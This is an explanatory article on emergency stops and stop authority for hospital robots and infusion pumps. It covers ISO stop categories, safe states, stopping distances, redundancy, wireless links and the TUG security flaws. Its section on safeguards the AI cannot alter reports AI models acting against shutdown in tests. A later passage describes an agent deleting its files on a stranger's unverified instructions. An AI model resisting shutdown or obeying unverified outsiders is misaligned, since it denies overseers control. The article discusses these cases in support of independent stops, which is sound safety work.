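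Two further rules in the 2015 edition are harder to apply to patients. The stop must end hazardous movement without creating additional hazards or requiring further intervention, and a person must be able to decide whether to press the button without considering the effects. These rules make the designer responsible for working out those effects in advance, because a nurse who sees a robot arm pushing into a patient's chest should not have to remember which stop category the arm uses.

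This is a sensible division of work, but it succeeds only if the designer can find a stop that is safe in every situation where someone might press the button. That is often possible for a machine that bends metal, but much harder for a robot that may or may not be holding a patient.

The standard allows an emergency stop to include other actions, such as reversing a movement. The stop may also have to keep some equipment running. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, a clamp that grips a workpiece by magnetism. If the magnet needs current to grip, cutting all power would release the workpiece. The same reasoning applies to hospital machines, which often hold things they must not release.

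The 1996 edition limited emergency stops to categories 0 and 1, both of which end with power to the actuators off. This rule probably reflects the risk that a live motor will start again. Under this rule, a machine that must hold a patient in place needs brakes that work without power.

ISO 13850 does not apply to machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. If it differs from a standard for a particular type of machine, the more specific standard takes precedence. Medical devices have their own standards, so ISO 13850 is more useful here as a statement of principles than as the final rule for every machine on a ward.

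### Safe state and essential performance

A safe state is the condition in which a halted machine poses acceptable risk to the patient and others. A machine can be motionless and still be extremely dangerous, for example when a radiotherapy machine stops turning with its beam on.

Essential performance is a clinical function of a medical device whose loss would create unacceptable risk. For a ventilator, this includes delivering breaths to a patient who cannot breathe alone. Being switched off is not a safe state for such a device unless another device or a person, such as a nurse squeezing a bag, takes over the function first. How quickly this must happen depends on how long the patient can do without the function.

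*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) cites a related idea from a standard for automated driving, the "minimal risk condition", which accounts for the risks of both continuing and stopping. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway has not reached this condition. The EU's AI Act likewise refers to a halt "in a safe state".

### A delivery robot in a corridor

A delivery robot that loses power at walking pace will coast unless its brakes close automatically. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users of its industrial equipment to keep everyone out of the zone of operation while a machine coasts down, which is impossible in a public corridor. Brakes that close automatically lock the wheels, and a tall cabinet may then tip or its contents may shift.

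If a robot stops in a corridor without power and its wheels are locked, staff may be unable to push it aside for a resuscitation team. A category 1 stop, in which the robot brakes under control and then cuts its power, is usually safer. The robot also needs a manual brake release that staff know how to find.

For a protective stop, category 2 is often enough. If a visitor steps in front of the robot and then walks on, it can continue a few seconds later. Patients don't usually depend on a delivery robot from one second to the next, so standing still is close to a safe state, provided the robot is not blocking a lift or a fire door. An urgent blood sample in its locked drawer is an exception, so staff need a way to open the drawer that doesn't rely on the robot working.

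### A lift robot holding a patient

A lift robot moving a patient from bed to chair supports the patient's whole weight. If a power cut also releases whatever holds the arm up, the patient falls. A free fall from half a metre takes about a third of a second, too little time for anyone to catch the patient. Loss of pressure in a hydraulic machine can have the same result. OSHA mentions an arm dropping on a worker as one consequence of a ruptured or leaking line.

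A well-designed patient lift has brakes that hold the load when the power fails. The patient is then suspended between bed and chair, possibly with a sling pressing on the chest or an infusion line pulled tight. This is better than a fall, but the patient is not safe until they are lying or sitting on something that bears their weight.

The safer response is to bring the lift to a controlled stop, hold the load, and then slowly lower the patient onto the nearest suitable surface. A category 2 stop allows the motors to hold and lower the patient. If the motors or their electronics are faulty, the lift must rely on its mechanical brakes and a lowering mechanism that works without electricity.

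Automatic lowering would sometimes be wrong. If the patient's hand is trapped between the lift and a bed rail, lowering the lift could crush it, and holding still would keep the pressure on. Someone has to look and choose the direction. Even after the button stops the movement, a person still has to get the patient down, so it is difficult for a loaded lift to meet ISO's requirement that a stop create no additional hazard "without any further intervention".

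### A surgical robot with instruments in tissue

Cutting all power during an operation may stop an instrument while it is gripping an artery or holding back the liver. If the joints lock, the instrument stays where it is while the patient's tissue keeps moving with each breath. If the jaws lose their force, a vessel they were closing may start to bleed. If the camera or its light also goes off, the surgeon will have to deal with this without being able to see.

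A controlled stop that holds the arms still and keeps the camera, light and grip working is usually safer than cutting the power. If power stays available, as in a category 2 stop, the surgeon can release the tissue and withdraw the instruments while still able to see them. When the robot cannot recover, the team has to remove it by hand and finish the operation another way, which takes practice.

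Different parts of a robot may need different stops. On a bone-milling robot, the cutting burr should lose power at once, because every further turn can damage tissue, while the arm should hold its position so that the burr does not drag across the bone as it slows. ISO uses the term "span of control" for the part of a machine that a particular emergency stop device controls. The surgical team needs to know whether the red button stops the cutting tool, the arms or both, and what it leaves running.

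### A pump that sustains blood pressure

In intensive care, an infusion pump may deliver a drug such as noradrenaline, which narrows the blood vessels and keeps blood pressure up. The body clears noradrenaline within minutes, so if an instant power cut stops the flow and no battery takes over, the patient's blood pressure can collapse soon afterwards, even though the pump looks safe. Delivering the drug at the set rate is part of the pump's essential performance.

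The safest response to many faults is therefore to keep the drug flowing. If a closed-loop pump detects that its blood pressure sensor is unreliable, it should stop adjusting the dose, sound an alarm, and continue at a fixed rate that a clinician has approved. The last rate the software set may be a poor substitute, since the faulty sensor could already have made it too high or too low.

A pump that is delivering far too much drug has to stop, but a nurse needs to have a second pump ready, or prepare one very quickly, so that the patient gets the right dose instead of none. The balance is usually different for a pump giving a strong opioid for pain, because an overdose can stop the patient's breathing, while an interruption mostly means pain. The same model of pump may be used in both cases. The safe state depends on the drug and the patient as well as the machine, so the manufacturer cannot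 fully determine it in the factory.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

In all four cases, the stop also has to come in time. For a moving robot, simple mechanics give the distance that it covers between the moment when danger appears and the moment when it comes to rest:

d = v(t_reaction + t_system) + v²/2a

Here v is the robot's speed, t_reaction is the time a person takes to notice the danger and press the button, t_system is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The first part is the distance the robot covers at speed v before braking begins, and the second is the braking distance.

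Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.0 metre per second, a slow walk, and brakes at 1.0 metre per second squared. Suppose also that a person takes 1.5 seconds to react and the system adds a delay of 0.2 seconds. The robot would travel 1.7 metres in the 1.7 seconds before braking and another 0.5 metres while braking, or 2.2 metres in all.

If a sensor triggers the stop, there is no human reaction time to include. The robot travels 0.2 metres before braking and 0.5 metres while braking, for a total of 0.7 metres. The assumed 0.2 seconds is not especially demanding. Microsoft's rules, for example, require pressure-sensitive safety mats that respond in less than 0.1 seconds. The next table gives the distances at other speeds, with the other values unchanged.

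| Speed | Stop by a person | Stop by a sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.98 m | 0.23 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.2 m | 0.7 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 3.7 m | 1.4 m |

If a visitor steps out of a doorway one metre in front of the robot travelling at 1.0 metre per second, a working sensor stops the robot 30 centimetres short. If a person has to stop it instead, the robot hits the visitor at full speed, because it covers the whole metre before the brakes act. It would still hit a visitor who stepped out two metres away, at about 0.6 metres per second.

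Better brakes help little when a person has to press the stop button. Doubling the deceleration shortens the stopping distance from 2.2 to 1.95 metres and makes a tall load more likely to tip. A very alert person with a hand already on the button might react in half a second, which gives a stopping distance of 1.2 metres, but the robot would still hit the visitor one metre away. The button is also often on the robot itself, so the person may first have to catch up with it. Lower speeds and good sensors are the realistic protection against hitting someone that close.

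Sensors don't detect everything. Microsoft's rules require a safety mat to detect a weight of 30 kilograms, which is reasonable for adult factory workers, but a mat that only just meets this requirement could miss a small child.

A manual stop is much more useful against a danger that continues or repeats. In the Arizona State University incident, nobody could have reacted in time to prevent the first impact, but a bystander with access to a stop button might have halted the robot when it reversed. Someone at the bedside can stop an arm that keeps pressing on a patient, or take a robot out of service after it clips two door frames.

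With pumps, a delay of a second or two hardly matters. If a pump is running at ten times the intended rate, a nurse who corrects it after one minute instead of ten prevents nine-tenths of the excess dose. She may also notice a problem from the patient's colour or breathing when all the pump's sensors show normal operation.

### A stop in six steps

*ARC-2*, a preprint about checking robots continuously after deployment, proposes a "safe transition" for machines that cannot simply halt. Eide and Holt, who wrote it, work at Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools for autonomous systems, and they declare this as a competing interest. The proposal depends on a distinction between withdrawing a robot's authority to act and physically stopping it. In their example, a robot is moving a patient from bed to wheelchair, and withdrawing its authority halfway could cause the harm that the rules are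 supposed to prevent.

The transition has six steps:

1. Fallback control. The robot loses its full authorisation and continues in a restricted mode with defined safety margins.
2. Reduced speed and autonomy. Both fall to the minimum that the robot needs to bring the current task to a safe intermediate point.
3. Safe intermediate state. The robot completes the current action as far as that point, for instance by returning the patient to a supported position.
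4. Handover. The robot requests a qualified person and reports its current state, the reason for the request and what the handover requires.
5. Controlled stop. If nobody completes the handover in time, the robot makes a category 1 or category 2 stop, depending on the task and the surroundings.
6. Emergency stop. If the robot breaches a hard safety limit, it may need a category 0 stop at once, whatever it is doing.

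Steps 1 to 5 suit the lift robot well because the patient reaches a supported position before the robot gives up control, and the controlled stop comes only after that. The fourth step also requires the robot's authorisation to specify the qualifications of the person who takes over, the longest acceptable wait, and what happens if no such person is available. A lift robot would have to meet these requirements before anyone used it on a night shift with two nurses for the whole ward.

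The third step, however, relies on the robot to finish a delicate movement just after something has gone wrong with it. This is reasonable if its performance has drifted slightly, but much less so if it can no longer recognise people. Eide and Holt give that failure as an example of one that needs an immediate response. Their response is to narrow what the robot may do at once, which also starts the six-step transition. The preprint does not explain how a robot that cannot detect the patient should safely finish moving her.

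The sixth step could undo the protection provided by the earlier ones. Eide and Holt count a collision, force above the set limit and a sudden exit from the approved operating conditions as breaches of hard limits. A patient who grabs the bed rail during a transfer might easily push the force over its limit. If the robot then cuts power "regardless of task state", the patient's safety depends entirely on the mechanical brakes. Eide and Holt write that such a breach "may require" a category 0 stop, but they give no rule for deciding when. Elsewhere they say the same breaches trigger the whole transition, so it is unclear whether the robot should start at step 1 or go directly to step 6.

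The proposal is also untested. Eide and Holt report no trial on real or simulated robots, have no operating data from which to set the thresholds, and give no time limits for each step. They invite hospitals and researchers to supply these. They also leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws authority needs the formal reliability rating that engineers give to safety functions. For now, a hospital can use the six steps as a checklist for questioning a vendor, but it has no evidence that a robot following them would harm fewer patients.

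*ARC-2* treats restarting as a separate matter and adds to the requirements of ISO 13850, under which someone resets the button by hand and can then restart the machine. Eide and Holt want a robot whose authorisation has been suspended to work first in a "shadow mode", in which a person confirms every consequential action before the robot carries it out, and then to undergo a supervised trial and an audit of the original failure. These steps would be excessive after a visitor has pressed the button by mistake, but sensible after a robot has injured someone and nobody yet knows why.

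### Layers of protection in a laboratory robot

An ultrasound robot at Imperial College London combines several kinds of stop. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Online 4D Ultrasound-Guided Robotic Tracking Enables 3D Ultrasound Localisation Microscopy*. Its arm moves a probe to follow tissue that shifts with breathing. The team tested it without patients, on a phantom made from a block of gel with tiny channels in place of blood vessels. A motorised stage moved the phantom back and forth over 20 millimetres.

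The robot has four levels of protection. First, the main computer does not send a movement command if the target lies outside a small permitted space. This space extends 50 millimetres from the centre in each sideways direction but only 5 millimetres towards or away from the target. Second, the robot's own control box enforces the same limits, so it can reject a bad command that the main computer has let through. The third level is an emergency stop button that cuts power to the arm's motors. The fourth is a remote-controlled socket that disconnects the entire robot.

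The automatic limits are necessary because a person would be too slow to stop the arm. The team set its top speed at 50 millimetres per second, at which it would travel 75 millimetres in a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, well beyond the edge of the permitted space. It could cover the 5 millimetres permitted in depth in a tenth of a second. The button and the socket are for when both sets of limits have failed or someone sees a danger that the limits do not cover, such as a colleague's hand under the probe.

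Yan and colleagues designed these levels for a laboratory where people are present while the robot moves. A probe that stays pressed down after the power goes off does not matter on a gel block, but it would hurt a patient with a tender abdomen. A version for clinical use would need a stop that also relieves the pressure, either by backing the probe away or by leaving the arm loose enough for someone to push it aside.

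### An override for nurses

In *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics*, Kim (2026) proposes a framework in which nurses help to train ward robots and can interrupt them at any time. The robot would make a hard stop by itself if it exceeded a force limit, if its confidence in what it was doing fell below a threshold for the task, or if it met a situation unlike those in its training. A nurse could also step in through a software override, with a target response time under 500 milliseconds. The system would log every override for later review.

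In the corridor example, replacing the assumed system delay of 0.2 seconds with the override's half a second would increase the stopping distance from 2.2 metres to 2.5, because the nurse's own reaction time is added to the delay. The override would be useful for redirecting a robot that is heading into the wrong room, but it would not stop the robot in time to protect a visitor who steps out just in front of it. Because it is a software command, it is also closer to a pause than to an emergency stop in ISO's sense, whereas the button on the Imperial College robot cuts power to the motors.

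Kim's general principle is that a robot should stop and call for help when it is uncertain. This suits the framework's first tasks, such as carrying supplies and fetching equipment, where a halted robot is mostly an inconvenience. Kim permanently excludes giving medication, which avoids the problem of the blood pressure pump. Robots could later help reposition patients, once they have passed further checks. Stopping and calling for help would then not be enough, because a robot that became uncertain halfway through turning a patient would also have to keep supporting her until help arrived.

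The framework is conceptual, and the 500 milliseconds are a design target that nobody has yet tested on a ward. Kim proposes a pilot in a clinical area without patients to measure the override's delay before any supervised use on a working unit. The confidence thresholds have not been set either. Thresholds that are too strict will make the robot stop and call nurses so often that they begin to ignore it, while loose ones will let it continue when it should stop and call them.

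## Keeping the stop independent of the AI and secure

Kim's override for nurses depends on the robot's own software. If that software has frozen or is causing the dangerous movement, pressing the override may do nothing. Staff are most likely to need a stop when the software is malfunctioning, so the stop should work without it.

### Three routes from the button to the motors

The simplest independent stop is a hardwired circuit. A small current through the button holds a heavy switch, called a contactor, closed, and the contactor feeds power to the motors. Pressing the button interrupts the current, a spring opens the contactor, and the motors lose power, all without software. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so the machine stops. But a single failure can still defeat a circuit this simple. If the contactor's contacts weld together, power keeps flowing even when someone presses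 the button. If damage to the cable lets the button's two wires touch, the current bypasses the button and the contactor stays closed. The circuit also can only cut power, which is unsuitable for a robot holding a patient.

A separate safety controller is a small computer with its own processor and its own connection to the brakes and motors. It runs a short, fixed program. It can bring an arm to a controlled stop, hold a load, or cut power to a bone cutter while the arm stays still. An error in its program or settings can make it fail. For example, if an engineer has assigned the stop button to the wrong arm, pressing the button will stop that arm, even if the controller is otherwise working correctly.

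The third route is a request to the AI planner, for instance when a nurse says "stop" or taps a tablet. The planner has to receive the request, interpret it correctly and act on it. The request fails if the planner hangs, which may be why the nurse wanted to stop the robot. This route is still useful for an ordinary pause, since the planner may have data showing that the robot is carrying a full tray and should put it down first. But a maker that offers only this route repeats the mistake made with the Therac-25, which relied on software where the earlier machine had hardware interlocks.

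### Safeguards the AI cannot alter

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that some AI models have acted against shutdown in tests, although the tests were stylised and cannot show how often this would happen in real use. As with a planner that hangs, the remedy is to put the stop where the planner cannot affect it.

AI researchers and officials have endorsed keeping the stop independent of the AI. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to the report, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. Developers should build the stop outside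 the agent's reasoning loop, as a privilege of the underlying system. Monitoring should also run independently of the agent, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own reports.

Bengio and colleagues cite similar rules from governments. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on a separate control plane, a layer of the system that the agent cannot change. A Chinese framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous operations.

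In a hospital robot, this would mean that the planner has no permission to change the safety controller's limits or disable the stop button. The safety controller would also need its own sensor readings. If it gets the robot's speed from the planner instead of from the wheels, it can act on a wrong speed reported by the planner.

The companion report was written mainly with software agents in mind, and some of its advice does not apply to machines that touch patients. A software agent's operator may be able to restore a deleted file, but nobody can take back a drug that a pump has delivered. Bengio and colleagues also limit their controls to compromised, misused or malfunctioning agents, and leave aside agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals. The principle also doesn't specify how reliably a stop must work, although machine engineers have figures for this.

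### Performance levels

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. The main ISO standard for it in machinery is ISO 13849-1. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's 2023 edition in detail. The standard grades each safety function, such as "stop the arm when someone presses the button", from level a to level e. The grade depends partly on how often the function suffers a dangerous failure, a fault that would prevent it from working. The table converts the hourly probabilities published by IDEC, a maker of safety switches, into failures per million hours.

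| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time to one failure, running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These times seem long for one machine but less so for a fleet. A hospital group that runs 100 robots around the clock accumulates 876,000 hours a year. If the robots' stops are at the weaker end of level d, the group should expect nearly one stop a year to develop a dangerous fault. The fault causes harm only if somebody needs the stop before anyone finds the fault.

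Designers reach the higher levels through redundancy and self-checking. Redundancy means adding a second channel, a complete path from the button to the motors that can stop the machine by itself. Self-checking means that the machine tests its own safety parts. Engineers measure it by diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect, and count coverage below 60% as none.

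The standard also sorts designs into categories, which are unrelated to the stop categories, and sets a maximum level for each. A single channel without self-tests can reach level b, or level c if all its parts are of a well-tried type. With self-tests, it can reach level d. Only a design that keeps working after any single fault can reach level e.

A self-test that finds a welded contactor helps little unless something else can cut the power. Some faults also stay hidden until somebody uses the stop, because a contactor that has stuck shut looks normal while the robot is supposed to be running. For such parts in two-channel designs, Hauke and colleagues cite a minimum of one test a month at level e and one a year at level d. They prefer automatic tests because people skip manual ones that are inconvenient or come at a busy time. If a robot's stop can be tested only by pressing the button,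 the hospital should put that test on its maintenance schedule.

The calculation behind these levels counts an unnecessary stop as a safe failure, which is reasonable for a factory press but not for a pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure. A hospital should therefore ask the maker how often the stop fails and how often the machine stops unnecessarily.

### Two channels and a shared cause

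Suppose a stop channel fails once in every 1,000 presses of the button, and the designer adds a second channel with the same failure rate. If the channels fail independently, both will fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 presses, or once in a million.

Some faults, however, disable both channels at once. Engineers use β for the share of a channel's failures that have such a common cause. If p is the probability that one channel fails, the probability P that both fail is approximately

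P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures from a common cause, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. The results for p at one in 1,000 are as follows.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | once in 1,000,000 presses | 1,000 times |
| 2% | once in about 48,000 presses | 48 times |
| 10% | once in about 9,900 presses | 10 times |

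At 10%, the shared cause accounts for 99% of the remaining risk. A third identical channel would hardly help, because the same cause would disable it too. A single channel whose self-tests caught 90% of its failures in time would do about as well as the pair. Hauke and colleagues also conclude that a share of 10% or more almost eliminates the advantage of redundancy.

To limit the share of failures that disable both channels at once, ISO 13849-1 requires a design to score at least 65 out of 100 points on a checklist of eight countermeasures. Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference earns 25 points, using different technology in the two channels earns 20, and physical separation earns 15. The standard's simplified calculation assumes a share of 2% for any design that passes. This figure is a convention, and Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can at best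 estimate the share without a detailed failure analysis. A design that earns nothing for different technology can still score 80, so two identical channels can pass even though a mistake in their common software would disable both. Identical channels therefore depend heavily on the standard's separate requirements for preventing software errors.

Causes that can disable more than one safeguard are easy to overlook on a ward. If a delivery robot's red stop button and wireless handset both act on the same contactor, neither can stop the robot if the contactor's contacts weld together. Disinfectant that seeps into the casing can damage two circuits at once. A second AI model that checks the first is less independent if engineers trained both on the same images. If those images include few people lying on the floor, both models may fail to recognise a patient who has fallen.

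### Wireless stops and lost connections

A wireless handset lets a nurse stop a robot without catching up with it, but the stop then depends on a radio link. IEC 62745 is a standard for such controls (IEC, 2017). The link may be down when somebody presses the button, so the machine has to monitor the connection continuously and stop if it is lost. According to FME (2024), a Dutch industry association, the machine must stop automatically within 0.5 seconds of losing the connection. The handset must show clearly whether it is connected, and using it must not disable any other emergency stop.

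At 1.0 metre per second, a gap of half a second can add half a metre to the stopping distance. A remote supervisor faces two more delays, because the video arrives late and the command takes time to travel back. If each delay is 0.3 seconds, the corridor robot in the earlier example travels 2.8 metres before it stops instead of 2.2.

Safety engineers do not need to trust the hospital's wi-fi if the equipment at each end treats the network as unreliable, as Hauke and colleagues describe. Each message can carry a running number, a time stamp, and data for checking its contents and its sender, so the receiver can recognise a message that is late, repeated, corrupted or from the wrong source. If a message is late, the receiver stops the machine, so a poor network causes extra stops.

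The problem is worse when the robot moves. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) considers an emergency stop on a robot that moves from one radio cell to the next. A delivery robot may cross several cell boundaries on one trip. If switching cells takes longer than the permitted gap, the robot will stop at each boundary, possibly in a lift doorway.

A machine's response to a lost link should depend on what the link was for. A delivery robot that loses its scheduling server still has its sensors and its stop button, so it can continue to a place where it blocks nobody and wait there. If it loses the link that carries a wireless stop, it should brake at once. A lift robot should hold the patient and let staff lower her with controls on the machine. A remotely controlled ultrasound arm should ease the probe off the skin. FME allows a controlled stop in place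 of an emergency stop where this avoids a hazard, which suits the lift and the ultrasound arm. A pump that sustains blood pressure should keep running, as it should after a sensor fault. Once any of these machines has stopped, it should not restart until a person has checked that it is safe, even if the signal returns.

### The TUG vulnerabilities and false stops

Vendors also use network links for maintenance, and outsiders could use these links to get in. Under ISO 13849-1, the safety controller must keep working fully during remote access unless the maker's instructions specify other protection. Hauke and colleagues explain that designers usually achieve this by separating the safety controller from the part of the machine that allows remote access. If the vendor only needs data, a data diode can let it out while blocking anything coming in. Maintenance staff on site then keep full control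 of the machine, and the vendor advises them remotely.

The best-documented security flaws in hospital robots were in Aethon's TUG delivery robot. The security company Cynerio found them in December 2021 and worked with Aethon to fix them, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*. *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists five vulnerabilities in the server that controls the robots, the most serious rated 9.8 out of 10. An intruder could have disabled the system, taken full control of the robots or obtained sensitive information. The US health department alerted hospitals on 13 April 2022 through HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022). Aethon corrected the flaws in version 24 of the server software and checked every site to install the update and make sure firewalls were active. CISA knew of no public exploits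 of the flaws.

Because one server controls many robots, a single intrusion could have affected a whole fleet. The server is a common cause of failure, like a shared contactor. If a robot's own button cuts power to its motors directly, a person standing beside it can still stop it after an intruder has taken over the server, whereas a stop command that passes through the server might not work.

Attackers can also target safety controllers. According to Perez, investigators in 2017 found malicious software aimed at the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant only because the software had accidentally shut the plant down.

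An attacker can cause harm by triggering a false stop. Halting a hospital's delivery robots delays medicines and samples, and halting its pumps or ventilators can kill patients. Machines that stop whenever they lose a signal are more vulnerable, because an attacker can stop them by disrupting the network. An AI planner adds another weakness if it accepts stop requests from anyone. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down and deleted its files on a stranger's instructions, without verifying who he was.

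The best protection is a stop that leaves the patient in a safe state, because a false alarm then causes little more than a delay. Hospitals also need to be able to work without the machines, for example by having porters carry urgent samples when the robots are out of service. For life-sustaining devices, it would be sensible to refuse all stop commands from the network and leave the decision to someone at the bedside who can take over the treatment.

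Passwords and identity checks make sense for remote stops but not for the button on the machine. A person at the button can halt only one robot, is usually visible to others and may have no time to log in. A remote command might halt 50 robots at once, and the sender may not be able to see which of them is blocking a fire door or holding a patient.

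## What stop authority is and who holds it

Stop authority is the recognised right to halt a machine without asking permission first and without being punished for a stop made in good faith. Anyone nearby can halt a machine if its stop button needs no password, but the hospital still has to decide who is allowed to.

The right to stop a machine is recognised if the hospital has put it in writing and the people around the machine accept it, including a senior surgeon who would rather carry on. A nurse who has to phone a supervisor first does not have this right. A stop is in good faith if the person honestly believed there was a danger, even if they were wrong. Protecting only correct stops would be of little use, because nobody can be sure of the danger in the second or two available.

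### Being able to stop a machine and being allowed to

A person may be physically able to stop a robot without having the authority to do so. Suppose a lift robot is raising a patient when a nurse notices that the infusion line has caught on the bed rail. She can reach the red stop button, but hospital policy reserves it for the vendor-trained operator, who is looking at a screen. She calls out to him, but the line tears loose before he understands her.

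On another ward, any staff member may stop a delivery robot. One has rolled into a bathroom doorway and is pushing against a patient's walking frame. The nurse behind the robot has the authority to stop it, but she cannot reach its only button, which faces the patient. A policy change would have helped the nurse beside the lift robot, but this nurse needs the robot to have a second button or a wireless handset.

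Stop authority also differs from a veto, which comes before the machine acts. If a surgeon rejects a bone-milling robot's cutting plan, the robot does not move. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) calls this arrangement "human in the loop" because the machine cannot proceed without approval. In a "human on the loop" arrangement, the machine runs by itself and a supervisor can interrupt it. If the person is distracted, a machine that needs approval waits, but a supervised machine keeps going. Approving a plan does not replace the ability to stop the robot once it is cutting.

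A clinical override is a decision about treatment. If software recommends a higher drug dose and the doctor chooses a lower one, the pump keeps running. Overriding the software takes a clinical qualification, but a porter who sees a lift robot trap a patient's hand should not need a clinical qualification to stop the robot.

Makers and regulators can also withdraw or recall a product, which affects every unit and is usually much slower. A recall does not necessarily take the product out of use. Perez cites two million Teslas that the American road safety regulator recalled in 2023 over a steering feature. The remedy was a software update, and every car stayed on the road.

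### Toyota's production line

The best-known model of stop authority comes from Toyota's car factories. It began with looms built by Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company. The looms halted when a thread broke, so they did not go on weaving faulty cloth. Toyota later gave its assembly workers the power to stop the line. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord, which lights a signal and calls a team leader. If the leader cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops.

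The worker needs no permission to pull the cord, and the line stops unless the leader intervenes. On modern trains, by contrast, if a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps going and the driver decides where to stop, according to Perez. This is sensible because passengers are easier to rescue at a platform than in a tunnel. But in 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm at Holland Park station, saw no response and could not open the doors. About 13 of them climbed out onto the track. A lift robot that continues to a supported position after somebody presses the stop button could frighten people in a similar way, so it should show at once that it has registered the press.

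Hospitals such as Virginia Mason in Seattle borrowed Toyota's idea of giving workers the right to stop work. A half-built car is not harmed by waiting on the line, but a halt in patient care can cause harm.

### Radiation and laser safety officers

Hospitals already give named people the power to stop some dangerous work. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule 10 CFR 35.24(g), a hospital licensed to use radioactive material must give its radiation safety officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to identify safety problems, to initiate, recommend or provide corrective actions, to "stop unsafe operations", and to verify that the corrections have been made.

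The wording is useful because a hospital that appoints an officer but gives her no time for the work has not met the requirement. She must also verify corrections, which keeps her involved after the stop. Some hospitals must also have a Radiation Safety Committee that includes a representative from the nursing service and one from management. The management representative cannot be the radiation safety officer, so the person who can stop work does not also have to speak for management.

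The rule applies to a radiosurgery machine that contains radioactive cobalt, but not to a linear accelerator like the Therac-25, which produces its beam electrically. In the United States, the states are mainly responsible for regulating accelerators.

ANSI Z136.3, the American standard for the safe use of lasers in health care, calls for a comparable officer, the laser safety officer, with the authority to monitor laser hazards and enforce controls on them. Hospital policies based on the standard typically let this officer suspend the use of a laser if the precautions are inadequate. The standard is voluntary, so the officer's power in each hospital depends largely on the hospital's own policy or on local law.

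Both officers are good precedents for giving a specialist power over a whole type of equipment, even when a busy department objects, but weaker precedents for stopping a machine within seconds. An officer responsible for every laser in a hospital cannot attend every operation, so somebody in the room still has to switch the laser to standby if a drape starts to smoulder.

### The right to stop work

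Some American workers have a more general right to stop work. The Department of Energy's *Worker's Rights* (2016) explains that 10 CFR 851 requires the department's contractors to provide working conditions free of known dangers. Under section 851.20 of the rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*, workers may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm to them and that there is no time for the normal reporting procedure. They may also stop work when they discover that employees are exposed to imminent danger or other serious hazards.

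Workers have the right to stop work, but they must use it in a "justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the procedures in their employer's approved safety programme. The Department of Energy's *Job safety and health* (2024), a workplace poster, lists the right to stop work in imminently dangerous conditions but does not mention these requirements. A worker who had read only the poster could stop work in good faith and then learn that she had broken a procedure. Management is partly responsible for preventing this, since it must establish the procedures and inform workers of their rights, according to the Department of Energy (2015).

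A hospital could borrow much of this, but it would have to extend the protection to patients. Section 851.20, which does not apply to hospitals in general, concerns dangers to employees. Its wording would not cover a nurse who saw a robot pressing on a patient's chest if no employee was at risk.

Most American workers have a right to refuse dangerous work but no authority to stop it. Perez cites *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, a 1980 Supreme Court case that recognised a worker's right to refuse work that he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. A nurse who refuses to stand next to a dangerous robot protects herself but does not stop the robot. A government can also halt work. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines a compliance order, which the Secretary of Energy can use to stop a contractor's work. Such an order can close an unsafe site,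 but it is too slow to help someone whose hand is trapped in a machine.

### Four questions about a patient-transfer robot

Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop button is useful only as part of a wider arrangement that settles four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. The table summarises his answers for an escalator and a chemical plant. The last column applies his questions to a robot that moves patients between bed and chair.

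| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | Patient-transfer robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | The stairs, at once and usually safely | The process, in stages, because an abrupt halt is dangerous | Movement at once; support only when the patient rests on a bed or chair |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Anyone present may halt movement; trained staff lower and release the patient |
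| On what evidence? | A hazard that people can see | Thresholds set in advance | A visible hazard, the patient's objection, or a breach of a force or position limit |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Everyone's | That of certified experts and officials | Everyone's for halting; trained staff's for what happens next |

A visitor who sees that a patient's foot has caught under the bed needs no training to know that the transfer robot should stop lifting, but getting the patient down afterwards does take training.

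A patient's objection should be enough to halt a transfer, even if the staff see nothing wrong. She may feel the sling cutting into her before any force sensor reaches its limit, and she is entitled to refuse the transfer.

Control over the robot may also be divided. Perez describes this problem for AI agents, where the developer, the business using the agent and the cloud provider can each stop only part of the system. If a transfer robot gets its plans from a vendor's server, the vendor can stop sending them, but only someone on the ward can get down a patient the robot is holding.

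### Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents

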